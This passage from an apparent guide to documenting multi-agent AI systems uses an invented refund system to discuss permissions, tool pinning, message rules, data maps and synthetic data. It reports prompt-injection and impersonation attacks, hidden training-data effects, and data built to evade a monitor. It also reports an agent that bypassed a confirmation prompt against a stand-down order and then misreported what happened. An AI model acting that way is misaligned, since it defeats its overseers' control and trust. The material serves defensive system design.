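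Evidence of refusals is not enough, because a tool that refuses every call would also pass. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring not only the attacks prevented but also wrongly refused calls, the burden on users and added delay. The retailer's test should include an automatic refund of exactly €100, which ought to succeed.

### Reach through other agents

In the refund system, 4 of the 16 possible pairs of agent and tool are direct permissions. Coordinator can tell Payments to issue a refund, but it has no direct permissions itself, so a list of only those permissions makes it look like the safest agent.

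Two tables are enough to calculate what each agent can really reach. *P* has a row for each agent and a column for each tool, with a 1 where the agent may call the tool and a 0 elsewhere. *D* has a 1 where the agent in the row may instruct the agent in the column. Chains of instruction come from multiplying *D* by itself: *D*² shows who can instruct whom in two steps, and *D*³ in three. With four agents, no chain needs more than three steps. Adding the chain of no steps, in which an agent acts for itself, gives

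*D*\* = *I* + *D* + *D*² + *D*³,

where *I* is the table that links each agent only to itself, and any total above 1 counts as 1. The reach table is then *D*\**P*. It has a 1 for an agent and a tool if some chain of instruction leads from that agent to one that may call the tool.

Coordinator may instruct the other three agents. The open question is whether Intake's messages to Coordinator count as instructions or only as data.

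| Agent | Customer messaging | Order lookup | Courier query | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Through Intake | Through Evidence | Through Evidence | Through Payments |
| Intake | Direct | Only if its messages are instructions | Only if its messages are instructions | Only if its messages are instructions |
| Evidence | No | Direct | Direct | No |
| Payments | No | No | No | Direct |

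If Intake's messages are only data, 8 of the 16 agent-tool pairs are reachable, counting the four direct pairs and Coordinator's four. If the messages are instructions, the total rises to 11, because Intake can also reach the order lookup, the courier query and the refund tool. It reaches the refund tool in two steps, by instructing Coordinator, which then instructs Payments. Intake passes on what customers write, so a customer who could get it to relay a command would have a route to the refund tool. If Evidence and Payments could instruct Coordinator too, every agent could reach every tool.

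The retailer should put both figures on the card, since the lower one holds only if the software and the model treat Intake's messages as data. The calculation ignores amounts. Coordinator can reach the refund tool, but it cannot get more than €100 refunded for an order without a person's approval. The calculation also leaves out influence through information. If Evidence wrongly reports that the coat never arrived, Payments may prepare a refund, even though Evidence cannot instruct Payments directly or through other agents.

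Who can reach which tools matters most when the tools are dangerous in combination. The MCP maintainers cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker who controls the untrusted content can try to make an agent with all three send out the private data. The Evidence agent has all three through its two permitted tools, because it reads customers' orders, receives answers from another company's agent, and sends queries to that company. The limit on what a courier query may contain is therefore one of the more important entries on the card.

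### One company's catalogue of 85 tools

Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe a larger set of tool entries in use at their company, which runs software for managing work orders, such as repairs in a chain of shops. The company gives its agents 85 tools. Each entry records whether the tool only reads data, makes changes, or has effects that are irreversible or extend beyond the caller's area. It also records the tool's origin, risk level and permissions, whether it needs approval, and which arguments identify a repeated call.

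Of the 85 tools, 44 are low risk, 24 medium and 17 high, and 20 require approval. The design allows up to six steps: search for the right record, settle any ambiguity, preview the change, carry it out, verify the result, and recover from errors. Most tools use only some of these steps. Preview is available for 25 tools and verification for 13. The paper classes 45 tools as read-only but lists only 38 without a step for carrying out an action, so the counts are not quite consistent.

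The software adjusts the risk level for each call. It adds a level for each of several conditions, including more than ten affected records, a batch of more than five items, and an action that nobody can undo. It subtracts a level if the call affects a single record and another if the call stays within the user's own shop. Calls rated high risk or above wait for approval. For example, creating 50 repair tickets in one's own shop adds two levels and subtracts one, so a call to a low-risk tool becomes medium-risk.

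This scoring would suit refunds badly. Nearly every refund is a single irreversible payment from the user's own shop. A high-risk tool that makes such a payment gains one level and loses two, so it drops to medium and would run without approval unless the tool's entry separately required it.

Pan and Hou report that over four weeks, agents made 1,247 calls that changed something, and the software escalated 23 of them (1.84%) unnecessarily. They also give an average escalation rate of 18.3%. If that is a share of the same calls, the software escalated about 228 of them, and roughly one in ten of those escalations was unnecessary. They do not count the risky calls that the software failed to escalate, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the system is safe.

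In a separate test, Pan and Hou gave the model MiniMax-M2.7 the same 50 tasks with conventional interfaces and with their own. It completed 32 tasks with the conventional interfaces and 44 with theirs. Errors from invented record identifiers fell from 14 to 2, but average response time rose from 3.1 to 4.6 seconds. The test changed the whole interface at once, so it doesn't show how much the previews or verification contributed. The evidence comes from one production system, described by its designers, and one model. It shows that a company can keep such entries for 85 tools, but the retailer shouldn't expect the same gains.

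### Tools that change after approval

A tool entry that was correct when approved may be wrong a week later. The NSA guidance warns that a server can often change what its tools do without new approval. In one demonstration it cites, a malicious server presented a harmless tool at installation and replaced the tool's instructions after the second use, which exposed a user's WhatsApp messages.

Most changes are probably not malicious, but they can still give an agent more power. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) compared 604 releases of 39 MCP server packages and found 580 backward-compatible changes to input schemas, meaning that every old call remained valid. Of these, 412 allowed arguments or values that the tool had previously refused. Many were trivial, but at least 76 affected what the tool acts on, where data goes or how an action runs. One update to Desktop Commander,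 a tool for running commands on a computer, let the agent choose which command interpreter to use, so a rule written for one interpreter was no longer enough to control what could run. The serious cases came from a few servers, and the sample was not random, so the figures do not give a rate for MCP as a whole.

The same study checked eight clients and related products. None of the six whose behaviour could be determined asked for fresh approval when a tool's schema widened.

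Suppose the payment company adds an optional argument to the refund tool for the account that receives the money. Every old call still works, and the permissions table still has a 1 for Payments and the refund tool. But Payments can now send money to an account other than the customer's card, which the system card prohibits.

Pinning would reveal this change. The retailer records the approved version and a hash of the tool's definition, a short code computed from its exact text. Software recomputes the hash whenever it loads the tool. If the new hash differs from the recorded one, the software blocks the tool until the owner has compared the definitions and updated the card. The hash should cover both the schema and the description. A hash of the schema alone would miss new instructions hidden in the description. A scanner that Ameur and colleagues tested failed to detect that a schema had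 been widened because it hashed only the description.

The disadvantage of pinning whole definitions is the number of approvals. The releases in the study would have required 2,004 new approvals of existing tools, 807 of them only because a title or description had changed. Ameur and colleagues propose requiring approval only when a schema allows something new or the software cannot determine whether it does, which reduces the total to 645. Their rule would not require approval if a tool's behaviour and description changed but its schema did not. The retailer has only four tools, so pinning whole definitions would probably be manageable.

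A hash of a tool's definition cannot detect a change in the tool's behaviour if the definition stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same calls to tools on 16 servers over 77 days and found that seven tools' responses drifted, although every recorded server version stayed the same. According to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), the official registry does not keep versions of tool definitions. It does version other information about servers, and in that information 40.6% of servers with several versions had changed their meaning or destination under the same identifier. The paper advises clients to pin the server's address and a hash of any installed package as well.

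The retailer can install a fixed package for a tool it runs itself, but the payment company runs the refund tool and can change it at any time. The refund tool's entry should therefore also include a few test calls with known results and the date they last passed. One test call could request a €101 refund without an approval number in the payment company's test environment, where the tool should refuse it.

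## Writing the rules for messages between agents and with people

The Payments agent issues a refund only after another agent reports that a case is ready. A wrong message can therefore cause a wrong refund even if every tool permission is correct. The message table in a system card sets the rules for each kind of message.

The refund system needs twelve entries. Six cover messages between Coordinator and the other three agents, and two cover the exchange between Evidence and Claims. The last four cover conversations with people, two for the customer and two for the employee who approves refunds. Here are three of the twelve.

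| Sender and receiver (all invented) | Intake to Coordinator | Claims to Evidence | Coordinator to Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Report a customer's request | Answer a courier query | Have a refund prepared and, within the limits, issued |
| Channel | The retailer's case queue | Reply to the courier query | The retailer's case queue |
| Format | Form with order number and problem; the customer's own words in a separate field | Form with parcel number, status and date | Form with case number, amount and Evidence's finding |
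| Instruction or data | Data | Data | Instruction |
| Authority carried | None | None | One refund, for this order and amount only |
| Logged | The form and the customer's original message | The reply as it arrived, before any summary | The form and the record of Evidence's finding |
| On silence | After ten minutes, Intake alerts the duty manager | After 24 hours, Evidence reports "no answer", never "not delivered" | Coordinator checks for a payment number before asking again |
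| On disagreement | If the order belongs to someone else, Coordinator returns the case | If the date conflicts with the retailer's records, Evidence reports both dates | If the amount exceeds the order's price, Payments refuses and an employee decides |

Without the entry for silence, an agent might treat a missing reply as an answer. For example, it might take a day's silence from Claims as evidence that a parcel was lost, when Claims was only offline.

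*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also proposes recording every handoff and giving every loop a budget and an automatic stop. In the refund system, Coordinator could return a case to Evidence at most twice before an employee takes it over.

### Coordinator, peers or shared memory

The length of the table depends on how the agents communicate. If one of *n* agents is a coordinator that handles every message, there are 2(*n* − 1) one-way links. If any agent may message any other, there are *n*(*n* − 1). Four agents therefore have 6 links with a coordinator and 12 without one, and ten agents have 18 and 90. With a coordinator, an auditor can also look in one place for the history of a case. If agents message each other directly, the auditor has to piece the history together from several logs, which is only practical if every message carries the case number.

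When agents share memory, they write to a common store that other agents read later, so there are few direct links between agents to list. The writer may not know who will read an entry, or when, so nobody is clearly responsible for noticing silence or disagreement. For each store, the card needs to list who may write, read, change and delete entries, and when entries expire.

A coordinator is therefore the easiest arrangement to document, but it adds a step in which one agent restates the task for another. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what gets lost in that step, using 600 office tasks with no attacker. In each task the user reserved some actions, for example by requesting a batch of supplier payments but forbidding the agents to issue any before approval. Averaged over five models, hierarchies with supervisors completed 97.1% of tasks and peer networks 86.1%. But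 the hierarchies took a reserved action in 11.7% of tasks, compared with 0.7% for peer networks and 0.4% for a single agent.

The rate rose from 2.7% with one level of supervision to 19.8% with three. The deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and tool calls, so depth may not be the only cause. More than 70% of the lost restrictions disappeared at the first handoff, however deep the hierarchy was.

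The choice of models also affected how often agents took reserved actions. Hierarchies that used GPT-5.6 Sol at every level did so in 1.0% of tasks. When Sol led and the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano carried out the work, the rate was 24.9%, higher than when Nano was used at every level (about 9%). Sol often left out the restriction when it restated the task. Sol workers usually avoided the reserved actions anyway, but Nano workers did not. A card should therefore show which model restates tasks and which one acts on them.

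Xu and colleagues also compared two remedies. One checked every action against the user's original request, which the software stored outside the chain of agents. This reduced reserved actions with every set of models and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. The other passed the permissions down the chain and let each agent narrow but never widen them. It eliminated reserved actions, but the agents narrowed the permissions so much that the software blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the tasks required.

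Given this result, the earlier advice to pass on an agent's limit as a separate value works only if no agent along the way can change that value. In the refund system, the customer's request and the refund limits should be in a case record that the agents can read but not change. The evidence comes from simulated office work without attackers, so the exact rates may not apply to a retailer.

### Instruction or data

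A handoff can also give a message authority that nobody granted. The instruction-or-data rule is meant to prevent this. An agent may treat a message as a command only if the message table marks that kind of message, from that sender, as an instruction, and it treats everything else as information. Text keeps the authority of its original source when an agent forwards, translates or summarises it.

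The wording of a message can't settle whether it is an instruction or information. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise some emails. A request inside one of those emails is something to report, though in another context the same words could be an instruction. A language model receives instructions and information in one stream of text, so developers train models to rank the sources. OpenAI (2025) assigns each instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. A common ranking puts the system's own instructions first, then the user, then the conversation so far, and tool results last.

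This ranking is too coarse for a multi-agent system. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that there are only a few message types and that all instructions of the same type get equal authority. Evidence receives both the order lookup and the reply from Claims as tool results, so they get equal authority, even though the retailer may trust its own records more than another company's agent.

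Summaries make the problem worse because they hide the source. Suppose a customer writes that an €80 jumper never arrived and that someone on the phone has already approved the refund. The customer may be honest, mistaken or lying.

| Agent (invented) | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Summarises the message as "jumper not received, refund approved" | Enters "not received" and leaves the remark about the phone call in the field for the customer's own words |
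| Coordinator | Treats the approval as settled and skips Evidence | Assigns the case to Evidence, because a customer cannot approve a refund |
| Evidence | Never sees the case | Finds no approval on record and learns from Claims that someone signed for the parcel |
| Payments | Receives "approved" in place of a finding and pays €80 | Receives no instruction until an employee has looked at the conflict |

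No agent in the middle column had to break a tool permission. Refunds up to €100 need no approval number, so they depend much more on the message rules than larger refunds do. The rule doesn't guarantee that the data is true. Claims could be wrong about the signature, and Evidence would still report it.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) states the principle that information must not become more trusted merely by passing from one agent to another. It also presents a design that keeps untrusted data from redirecting what agents do. This protection is guaranteed only in systems arranged as a tree, where each agent has one parent and communicates only through calls and replies. Peer networks and shared memory may have no clear boundary at which to apply the protection.

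Few products enforce anything like this rule. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products in April 2026. Fifteen could ask a person to approve an action during a run, but none let users label data as trusted or untrusted. Many accepted rules in plain language, which work only if the model follows them. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) turns the rule into a test for the software around a model, which Joshi's own software does not yet pass. The software should mark text from the web and from other agents as data, and never treat that text as a person's consent.

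The card should therefore state how the retailer enforces each "data" entry. For example, software that does not start Payments until Evidence has filed a finding works even if Coordinator misreads the customer's remark.

### Orders from people and proof of identity

People also need entries that state what they may tell the agents to do. A customer of the invented retailer can request a refund on their own order or withdraw that request. An approving employee can accept or refuse a draft refund, and the duty manager can stop Payments. Raising a limit requires a new version of the card, so nobody can do it by sending a message.

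These entries are useful only if the agents can tell who is writing. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested this in a live setting. They gave six agents email accounts and access to Discord, a chat service, and twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 in OpenClaw, open-source software for personal assistants. They could run commands on their own virtual machines and edit their own instructions. Each agent had an owner who was supposed to be in charge. The study describes eleven cases in which agents failed and several unsuccessful attacks, but does not estimate how often agents fail.

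The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, as long as the requests did not look harmful. One agent gave an outsider a list of 124 emails. In another case, a researcher changed their display name to the owner's. In the original channel, the agent noticed the impersonation because the researcher's permanent account identifier had not changed. In a new private channel, where it had no history to compare, the agent accepted the name and followed orders to delete its own memory and configuration files.

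A card should therefore identify people by an account identifier that every channel can check, never by name or tone. That is not enough for costly actions, because someone may have stolen the account. At the retailer, the employee has to log in to the approval system to give an approval and cannot send it as a message.

Two agents resisted an email from someone who claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They checked by asking for confirmation through the Discord account that the sender had said was compromised, then treated each other's agreement as further support. They reached the right answer, but the check would have given the same result if the account really had been stolen. In the "disagreement" entry of a message table, two agents that rely on the same source should count as one opinion.

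### When agents warn each other

In one case from the same study, communication between agents made them safer. A researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Their owner later told both to check their email, and they posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Although no one had told the agents to compare the requests they received, Doug read Mira's summary and warned that the researcher was making the same series of requests to both of them. Mira replied that it would stop carrying out such requests from the researcher and asked the owner how cautious to be.

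In another case, the same openness let harmful rules spread. One agent stored a link to a shared rules document that an outsider could still edit. The outsider added harmful rules, and the agent followed them. It also passed the link to a second agent without being asked. In a later test, a researcher posing as the owner invented an accusation against a person, and the agent emailed the accusation to its whole contact list.

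If agents accepted any warning that made them more careful, a false warning about an honest customer could block every refund that person asks for. The retailer's table could let an agent pause a case when another agent sends a warning, while treating the warning as data rather than an instruction. It could also require an employee to decide within a day whether the warning is justified.

Conversations between agents also need a stopping point. Researchers told two agents to answer each other's messages and add a follow-up question each time. The exchange ran for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text by which providers usually charge. In an earlier false alarm, a person had been prompting the agents every few messages, but the owner mistook the exchange for an endless loop and shut down an agent in a panic. A log that separated human messages from agent messages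 would have made the human prompting obvious.

*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) tested OpenClaw on fixed tasks that contained traps for similar failures. OpenClaw kept the user's trust in 74% of runs, while Fo, which appears to be the developers' own agent, did so in 94%. Part of the gap may come from the instructions the developers had written for Fo, which OpenClaw ran without.

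### Disclosure and handover to a person

Customers should know whether they are writing to a person or to software. Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required this since 2 August 2026. *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (Fadilpašić, 2026) notes that the requirement took effect even though the penalties for high-risk systems were on hold. It applies to AI systems meant to interact directly with people, and according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the European Commission's guidelines include AI agents among their examples. The duty does not cover simple automation, such as fixed replies chosen by a rule.

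Covington, another law firm, explains that people must receive a clear notice by the first interaction. No notice is required if the use of AI is already obvious. The retailer would be unwise to rely on this exception, since a customer chatting about a missing coat could easily mistake a fluent agent for an employee.

The duty falls on the system's provider, roughly the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. The retailer is therefore probably Intake's provider, even though another company made the model. The model may also have its own rule. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even while playing another persona.

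The card could require Intake's first message in every channel to state that the customer is writing to an AI system and can ask for a person. Intake would repeat the notice if a case moved from chat to email. Coordinator, Evidence and Payments do not write to customers, so they do not need a customer notice. Evidence would need a similar notice if an employee of the courier company started answering its queries.

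A handover to a person needs its own entry, although the steps for deciding when to escalate belong elsewhere in the card. Intake tells the customer which team is taking over and sends that team the full conversation, the case record and any promises already made. It then stops replying until an employee returns the case, because a customer who received replies from both would not know which to believe. Software should enforce the stop, since an agent in *Agents of Chaos* announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding but still answered whenever someone new addressed it.

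### What a written rule can prevent

An incident in a university research group is a good test of how much the written rules in a message table can do. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reconstructs the incident from system logs. The group used six agents, including a primary agent for daily work, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an oversight agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6.

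The head of the group asked both agents about a new software tool. The primary agent recommended installing it immediately, the oversight agent objected, and the head decided to wait. The oversight agent then sent the primary agent a message to stand down, and the primary agent acknowledged it.

Six hours later, the head forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion and asked for any insights from the day. The primary agent presented the tool as the solution to the group's technical problems. The head replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent answered that it would install the tool "with your approval" and began at once. When a confirmation prompt blocked the first attempt, the agent repeated the command in a form that skipped the prompt. This installed 107 add-ons and overwrote the group's register of its own 17 add-ons. The agent then installed another program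 for the whole machine and tried a command that needed administrator rights, which it did not have. Twelve minutes after the thread arrived, the head told it to stop, and it did.

Better written rules might have prevented this. The agent's instructions were to ask first when uncertain, but also to be resourceful before asking. They did not rank the two or mention installing software. A message table could have made clear that "Continué" was not enough by stating that forwarded articles are data, that only a specific form of approval permits an installation, and that a refusal stands until the head withdraws it.

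But no written rule could have guaranteed a different outcome. The stand-down message was already a clear written order about this particular tool. Apart from the head's intervention, the only barrier that held was the missing administrator permission. Cuadros and Maiga conclude that software should enforce refusals and require fresh authorisation at each higher level of access. Yet the group's first remedy included another written rule, a "zero tolerance" policy in the agent's configuration file.

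The oversight agent found and removed the program for the whole machine about 18 hours later, but it missed the 107 add-ons and the damaged register. A fuller review found them after three days.

This is a single incident, and Cuadros built the system, ran it and took part in the events. The agent already had the goal of getting the tool before the thread arrived, so the case can't show that the thread caused the installation, and *Ambient Persuasion* doesn't claim that it did. Still, *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar risk at handoffs, where a bare "Continue" can make an agent more likely to finish its predecessor's plan. Even models that resist a goal given to them directly may pursue it when they inherit it from another agent.

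The retailer should therefore record a refusal in the approval system, not just in a message to Payments. If an employee refuses the €180 refund on Monday, the refund tool should still reject it on Tuesday, whatever Coordinator writes in between.

### Language and logs

The word "continué" was ambiguous partly because the head of the group used both Spanish and English with the agent. The retailer's card could specify English for messages between agents and require Intake to keep each customer's original words next to any translation. Approvals should use fixed choices that include the order and amount, because "OK" or "go on" could refer to several things.

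The channel entry should list who can read the channel. One agent in *Agents of Chaos* promised to reply only by email while it posted related content in a public Discord channel. In the research group, agents wrote messages to shared files and the head passed them on, so a person could read every exchange. This delayed messages by hours or up to a day, which would be too slow for handling 10,000 refunds a month.

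The log has to contain the messages and tool calls themselves, because an agent's own account may be misleading. The primary agent first reported that the installation had failed because a program was missing. It described a breach of its orders only later, when the head questioned it in detail. Someone who read only the first report might have installed the missing program.

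## Mapping data flows and the use of synthetic data

The card's data map follows each kind of data from its source, through the agents that handle it, to every store and recipient. For each copy, it gives the purpose, how long the copy lasts and how to delete it. This includes copies in logs that keep every message in full, since those logs duplicate whatever customers wrote. The map should also mark text that a model wrote, because an agent that reads "parcel lost at the depot" usually can't tell whether the words came from a database, a customer or another agent.

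### Drawing the map

A practical first step is to follow one case from the first message to the refund and note every place where software copies text. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a test of privacy in multi-agent systems, lists seven channels to check: final outputs, messages between agents, data sent to tools, data returned by tools, shared memory, logs, and files that agents create. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would add caches and vector stores (databases searched by similarity of meaning). If the card lists a cache and its retention period, staff can trace a leak to the cache instead of blaming the model.

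These are five entries from the invented retailer's map.

| Field (all entries invented) | Customer's message | Courier query | Case summary | Trace | Prompts at the model provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Customer | Order record | Case record | All four agents | All four agents |
| Agent | Intake | Evidence | Coordinator writes; Evidence reads | None; software writes it | Whichever agent calls the model |
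| Store | Case record | Courier company's systems | Shared case store | Retailer's log server | Provider's logs |
| Recipient | Coordinator | Claims | Evidence, in later cases | Operators and auditors | The provider |
| Purpose | Decide this refund | Find out whether the parcel arrived | Compare later cases | Reconstruct what happened | Run the model; detect abuse |
| Personal or confidential content | Name and anything the customer wrote | Parcel number, postcode | Depot and outcome only | Everything the agents exchanged | Everything in the prompt |
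| Retention | 24 months | 90 days, by contract | 12 months | 13 months | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Deletion | Refunds team | Retailer asks the courier company | Automatic, or along with the case | Automatic | Automatic; the retailer cannot start it |

Suppose the customer with the missing coat says nobody was home because of a hospital stay. The case record, the trace and the provider's logs then all contain that remark, so deleting the case record leaves two copies.

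The retailer can check its data-flow map by inventing a customer with a unique phone number, running the customer's case in a test copy of the system, and searching every data store for the number. El Yagoubi and colleagues used such planted markers. An exact search misses paraphrases, so they also looked for particular fields and had a language model judge the text.

Their results suggest that the internal channels deserve the most attention. One scheduling agent they audited confirmed an appointment without revealing anything private, but its message to a second agent contained the patient's complete medical record. They then ran 1,000 test scenarios on five models. Multi-agent systems revealed sensitive data that the task did not require in 27.2% of final outputs, compared with 43.2% for single agents. But messages between agents contained such data in 68.8% of runs, and shared memory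 did in 46.7%. At least one of these three channels leaked in 68.9% of runs, and an auditor who read only the final outputs would have missed about six in ten of those runs.

The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. The study also counts an unnecessary field in an internal message as a leak even if nobody outside the system sees it, so the figures measure exposure rather than harm. The remedy for the retailer is to check whether each recipient needs each field it is sent, since payments, for example, does not need information about the hospital stay.

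### Copies at the model provider

The provider's copy is easy to overlook because the retailer never sees it. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer in some cases, such as when the law requires it. Some API features need to store additional data. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* also gives a standard limit of 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties, enforcement of its usage policy, and services where the customer controls retention.

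Data retention depends on the model, the feature and the agreement, so an entry of "30 days" is incomplete unless it names all three. According to *API and data retention*, Anthropic keeps transcripts from its Managed Agents, which run on its servers, until the customer deletes them, and one kind of zero-retention agreement does not cover them. A group of "Covered Models" requires 30-day retention. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, even where a zero-retention agreement applies.

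Neither company trains models on this data without the retailer's permission. The map should record whether anyone at the retailer has given it, since a single setting could allow shoppers' messages to be used for training.

### Harmless items that combine

Rating each data item separately can miss what several items reveal together. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example with three agents. One matches customer numbers to names, another lists purchases, and a third holds insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can learn that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. They could then infer that he may be worried about a heart problem, although no agent had that information.

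In one set of tests, an attacking agent questioned several other agents that each held part of the answer. When the questioned agents only reasoned step by step about whether to reply, the attacker succeeded in over 60% of the sensitive cases. This rate is close to an upper limit because the attacker began with a correct plan for which questions to ask.

Two defences worked much better but also obstructed legitimate requests. Agents that tried to infer the questioner's aim blocked 89–97% of sensitive questions. However, legitimate tasks succeeded only 53–62% of the time, compared with 65–76% under simpler defences. Agents that pooled their histories of questions and answers, and let any one of them veto a reply, blocked 86–90% of sensitive questions, and legitimate tasks succeeded 66–70% of the time. The pooled history is a new store of sensitive information, so it needs its own entry on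 the map.

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of agent privacy, distinguishes this problem from two others. In one, someone deduces a hidden fact from a single answer. In the other, an agent sends accurate data to the wrong recipient or for the wrong purpose, so the map has fields for recipient and purpose. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) adds that leaks can build up along a chain of agents, because later agents reuse outputs that depend on earlier agents' private data, even though they cannot open that data.

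At the retailer, a customer might tell Intake, "I'm away until the 20th", and the order record has the customer's address. A case summary with both facts would suggest that the house at that address is empty until then. The retailer should therefore rate any data store that draws on several sources by what its contents reveal together. This is why the case summaries contain only the depot and the outcome.

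### Four uses of synthetic data

The case summaries are also synthetic data, meaning data generated by a model or simulation rather than recorded from people or events. A company may use synthetic data to train or tune a model, or to test a system with simulated users or cases. It may also train a model on its own system's outputs, or give its agents generated summaries, which they later treat as fact. Each use needs its own entry. The entries below are invented, and the two about tuning describe planned uses.

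| Field (all entries invented) | Training or tuning | Testing | Stored summaries | Reused outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Made-up complaints for a small model that sorts messages | Simulated customers who write to Intake | Summaries of closed cases | Intake's past replies, to tune its successor |
| Generating model and version | Model K, release of 12 May 2026 | Model K, release of 12 May 2026 | Model M, release of 3 November 2026 | Model M, release of 3 November 2026 |
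| Method | Variations on 300 real complaints | A script with each customer's aim and honesty | Coordinator summarises the original case record | Copied from the trace |
| Share of the total | 6,000 of 10,000 training examples | 400 of 500 test cases | All 10,000 summaries a month | 20,000 of 40,000 training examples |
| Checks | A person reads 600; final test on real complaints | A person compares 50 with real conversations | A person checks 500 a month | A person reads 1,000; tests before and after tuning |
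| Label | Separate file, by example number | "TEST" in the case number | Attached to each summary | Separate file, by example number |
| Permitted uses | Tuning the sorting model | Testing | Leads for Evidence | Tuning Intake, after approval |
| Barred uses | Final tests; live cases | Training; live cases | Sole reason for a refund or refusal; training | Proof of what happened in a case |

The effect of an error depends on which column it falls in. A bad training example can change how a model handles cases that look nothing like it. Unrealistic simulated customers can make a weak system appear reliable. A wrong summary affects only the cases in which an agent reads it. Reusing outputs can carry faults from one release into the next.

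The labels are needed because text easily moves from one use to another. A simulated complaint in the live case store would look like a real customer's claim. If the same complaint entered the training data, the model would later be tested on an example it had been trained on. Model K simulates the customers because Model M might word complaints in a way that Intake, which also runs on Model M, handles easily.

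### Why origin matters in training

An early reason to record the share of synthetic data was concern about model collapse. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) traces this concern to a 2024 study by Shumailov and colleagues, which found that a model's range of outputs can deteriorate when each generation trains on text from the one before. Unusual cases are especially at risk because a model seldom generates them. Later studies avoided collapse by combining synthetic data with real data. Collapse is therefore a reason to keep real complaints in the training set, but it hardly justifies rejecting synthetic ones.

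The share of synthetic data in a training set does not indicate the risk of subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. A "teacher" model instructed to be obsessed with cats continues lists of numbers. The lists never mention cats, and a person who read every one would find nothing to remove, but a "student" model trained on them sometimes starts to prefer cats too.

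Transfer is strongest when teacher and student are the same model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared students with control models trained on neutral numbers. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more than any control did, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. These were small models, but the difference is a good reason to record the exact generating model and version. Reusing Intake's replies to tune another copy of Model M would be the riskiest combination.

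*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Tang and colleagues also found subliminal learning when they trained every weight of a Pythia model, so avoiding LoRA is not a dependable safeguard.

Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait survives repeated training on model-generated data. They gave a model a preference for owls, trained a fresh copy on number lists it generated, then trained another on that copy's lists, and so on for ten generations. The original mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the untreated model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. When the researchers removed the model's standard instructions, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but measurements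 inside the model still showed traces of the preference. Testing behaviour under only one set of instructions could therefore miss an inherited trait. The rate of decline may not be typical, because the researchers chose two of the three starting models for how much of their output passed the filter.

A study from late 2026 shows the limits of checking the data itself. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude to write training examples that would make a small experimental model misaligned, meaning that it would behave in ways its developers did not want. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts, mostly with fiction and role-play. The test was deliberately one-sided and covered only one of several defences,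 and data that is harmful by accident would presumably be less effective. Still, an entry of "passed screening" is not enough to show that training data is harmless.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that a dataset's effect can depend on what else is in the training mixture. A model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing the name Michael. A student model trained only on those lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists without that name, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. They suggest that the student linked the German habit to the name because the ordinary lists showed the same task without that habit. In another experiment, clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers under one instruction from 6.7% to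 15.7%.

The language experiments used small models and data that the researchers constructed, and they cover fine-tuning, not the initial training of a large model. Even so, the retailer should test a model tuned on the final mixture, because separate checks of the 6,000 synthetic complaints and the 4,000 real ones could both miss a problem that appears only when the two sets are combined.

Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing or standardising features that reveal the source, such as tags that name the generating model, before mixing data, though they have not tested this. If every synthetic complaint began with "Written by Model K", that label could trigger a hidden behaviour in a model trained on the complaints. The retailer therefore keeps these labels in a separate file, linked by example number.

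### When a system only retrieves text

The refund system doesn't currently train any models. Evidence reads a summary as part of its prompt, which doesn't change Model M, so most of these findings are only indirectly relevant.
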